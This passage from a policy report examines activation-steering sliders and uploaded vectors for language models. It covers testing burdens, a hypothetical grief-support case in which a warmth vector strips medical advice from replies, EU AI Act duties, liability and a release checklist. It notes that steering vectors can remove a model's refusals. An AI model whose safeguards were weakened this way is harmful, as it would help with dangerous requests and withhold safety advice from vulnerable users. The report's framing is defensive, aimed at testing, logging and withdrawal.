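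Whether a provider should offer steering also depends on how much it benefits users. Even a small risk to safeguards is hard to justify if an instruction gives a user nearly the same control. Some results for emotion and personality suggest that steering can do things instructions can't, which would give a provider more reason to take on the work of testing it.

### How far the comparison with fine-tuning holds

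Some companies already let customers fine-tune models through an interface without giving them the weights. A service that accepts uploaded steering vectors is similar. In both cases, an outsider changes the model other than through the prompt, a change that looks harmless can weaken safeguards, and the company can inspect submissions, log their use and remove them.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker for testing. Fine-tuning produces one new model, which a company can test once before anyone uses it, while a set of sliders produces a different model at every setting. Five sliders with 11 positions each have 11⁵, or 161,051, combinations, and sending 100 harmful requests to each would mean judging about 16 million replies. Users can also move a slider during a conversation, so the model may change between the first message and the tenth.

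Vectors are also easier to copy than fine-tuned models. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a vector for one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes, and anyone with access to the activations and the contrast texts can rebuild it. Deleting a vector from one website therefore does less to prevent its use than deleting a fine-tuned model that never left the company's servers.

However, steering is easier to undo. A provider can set the steering strength to zero for all users, starting with the next request. It can also run the same question through the model with and without the vector to see what the vector changed.

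### A warmth slider in a grief-support app

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several parties contribute to one reply. Suppose a provider runs a model and accepts steering vectors from business customers. A small company sells a "warmth" vector built for that model, and the developer of a grief-support app adds a slider that sets its strength from 0 to 10. Nadia, whose husband has died, sets the slider to 9.

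She writes that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because she can't face the pharmacist who knew him. Without steering, the model would have sympathised and urged her to call her doctor. With the slider at 9, it only sympathises, and a week later she is in hospital. This case is invented, but a weak sadness vector did remove practical suggestions from a reply to a woman whose dog had died.

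Who should answer for the missing advice depends on why it disappeared. The table is a judgement about who was best placed to prevent this, not a statement of law.

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector suppresses advice at every strength | The vector's maker, by testing advice as well as tone | The maker's test results |
| The maker gave a limit of 5, but the app allowed 10 | The app developer | The maker's instructions and the app's settings |
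| The provider replaced the model, and the old vector now acts differently | The provider, by giving notice, and then the developer, by testing again | The model version behind each reply |
| Nadia added a second vector of her own | Whoever allowed untested combinations | Every vector active for each reply |

Nadia is never the person best placed to prevent the harm. She knows how the app makes her feel, but she can't tell that making it warmer also makes its medical advice worse. A clear warning would give her some responsibility, though less than a healthy adult choosing a writing style would have. Someone who downloads a model and a steering vector and runs both alone is in a different position, because nobody else can see or stop what happens.

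The vector's maker bears more responsibility if it sold the vector for grief support than if it published it as a research example. A developer who knew that bereaved people would use the slider but tested it only for tone can't pass all the blame to the maker.

Three of the four records in the table exist only if someone decided beforehand to keep them. Without those records, Nadia would struggle to show which party's decision harmed her, and each party could plausibly blame another.

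### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. It uses "provider" more broadly than this report does, to include anyone who develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. The developer of a general-purpose model is therefore its provider, and the developer of an app built on that model is probably the provider of the resulting AI system. None of the provisions discussed below mentions activation steering, so applying them to a steering vector or slider requires interpretation.

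A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own. The European Commission (2025) explained when this happens in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether

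*training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model*

Steering almost certainly falls below this threshold. For most models, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and adding a vector during use doesn't change them. For the most powerful models, it counts the cumulative compute used to train the model, which doesn't naturally include a change made while the model is running.

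Counting the compute used to build the vector would not change the result. The Commission approximates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the same model, the number of parameters cancels out, so only the token counts matter. One of the Commission's examples is a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts the one-third threshold at 1.1 trillion tokens. That is about 3.7 million times the 300,000 tokens used to build a vector from 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each.

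Compute doesn't reliably indicate how much steering changes a model, since a vector that takes minutes to build can remove refusals that took far longer to train. A regulator could argue that such a vector significantly changes systemic risk and so meets the broader condition despite the small amount of compute. The guidelines leave this argument possible because their compute threshold is only indicative. But the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third compute threshold, and it expects most fine-tuning and minor changes not to make someone a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

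The Commission's guidelines also say that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an interface, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. By analogy, when a person moves a slider on a company's website, the company is probably the modifier, not the person.

If the company's model poses systemic risk, the company must still assess and reduce risks arising from the model's use, which would reasonably include risks from a slider it offers. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

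Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A change to one of these systems is a *substantial modification* if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider if they were not already.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example close to a slider. A retailer's staff use the vendor's settings page to change how the system weighs job candidates and to lower the shortlist cut-off. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed the code or training data. Schnurr considers it an open question whether this is a substantial modification, and asks for guidance. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification,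 and its AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026.

The definition suggests a sensible way to separate foreseen changes from unforeseen ones in steering. If a vendor's initial assessment covers a slider's full range, any setting a customer chooses within that range is a foreseen change, while adding an untested vector is not. If the guidelines adopt this distinction, offering a menu of tested options will have a clear legal advantage over allowing uploads in high-risk systems.

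The grief-support app probably isn't high-risk as long as it only offers conversation. It could become high-risk if the developer sells it as a treatment, since some medical devices are high-risk under the Act. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance also treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. The developer would have time to prepare, since a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and those for uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027.

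The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI already applies to apps released after 2 August 2026. From 2 December 2026, providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither duty requires a developer to tell Nadia that a vector is active or to record its strength, so a developer who does so is probably going beyond these rules.

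### Usage policies, licences and liability

Providers of general-purpose models must give app developers documentation that includes the model's acceptable use policies, with some exemptions for open-source models. A policy that bans a purpose, such as fraud, should apply whether the user prompts or steers the model. A policy against bypassing safeguards is harder to apply to someone who adds a warmth vector and unintentionally weakens the model's refusals. A contract for a steering service should therefore state who may upload vectors, who tests them and how much notice the provider gives before changing the model.

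For open-weight models, the licence serves as the usage policy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licensors may still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

A blanket ban on steering would probably fail that test, because it would stop people from freely using and altering the model. The developer would then lose exemptions from some documentation duties. Only models without systemic risk qualify for those exemptions. A narrower ban, such as one on steering a model to help with violence, seems compatible with the guidelines. With either ban, the licensor can't see what happens on a private computer, so a licence mainly helps after someone has published a harmful vector or product.

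Whether Nadia can get compensation is a separate question. The EU planned an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap by treating software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so whether it applies could depend on when the app was released. Nadia would still have to show that the app was defective and that the defect harmed her, which again depends on the records.

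In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The act would most naturally help someone outside the conversation, such as a person deceived by a steered model's message. It could also help Nadia, who used the app herself, if the law's definition of a third party includes her. Whether she could sue the vector's maker depends on whether someone who supplies a few thousand numbers counts as an AI developer.

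### A release checklist

The checklist is for a provider or app developer who wants to offer a menu. The evidence for its six items varies a good deal.

| Item | Before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Run the competing-target test against the concepts users are most likely to confuse with the label | Good for the need to test, but from small models and few concepts |
| Refusals | Test harmful and harmless requests at every setting, in both directions, and repair or drop vectors that do damage | Good, from several open-weight models |
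| Strength limits | Find where the text fails and where refusals weaken, and cap the slider below both | Good |
| Combinations | Limit the total steering and test the settings most likely to cause trouble | Some for text quality, little for refusals |
| Logging | Record the model version and every active vector with its strength | None from experiments; the case rests on tracing harm |
| Withdrawal | Rehearse switching a vector off for everyone | None from experiments; the case rests on limiting harm |

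Diaconescu's experiment shows why a steering slider should stop well short of the strength at which text breaks down. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model repeated itself endlessly. Diaconescu recommends staying below 1.0 when fluency matters, but that limit applies only to one vector in one model. Fluent text also doesn't prove that the model still refuses harmful requests, so the provider needs to find separate limits for fluency and refusals.

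For combinations, a provider can cap the total instead of each slider. Let *s* be the sum of all the active vectors, each multiplied by its strength, and *c* the longest addition that passed the tests. Whenever *s* is longer than *c*, the software shortens it:

*s′ = (c ÷ length of s) × s*

If *c* is 1 and a user sets five perpendicular vectors to a length of 1 each, their sum has a length of about 2.24, and the software reduces each to about 0.45. Limiting the sum prevents the excessive steering that separate limits allow. It doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, since Hewitt found two vectors that together made a model do a third task. The provider should also test pairs of vectors, all the sliders at their limits, and the combinations that users choose most often.

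Logging settings in a grief-support app creates a privacy risk, because a stored setting can reveal that someone is bereaved. The developer can reduce this risk by storing settings separately from names, deleting them after a fixed period and letting users see what the app has stored. Deleting them too soon would leave a person like Nadia without evidence, so the period should be long enough for people to discover harm.

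Withdrawing a vector can upset people, since a bereaved user may find that a familiar voice has turned cold overnight. If the problem is minor, the developer can warn users and lower the strength over several days. If the vector weakens refusals or removes medical advice, the developer must remove it at once and explain why on the screen. When the provider changes the model, the software should automatically disable every vector until someone has tested it on the new one.
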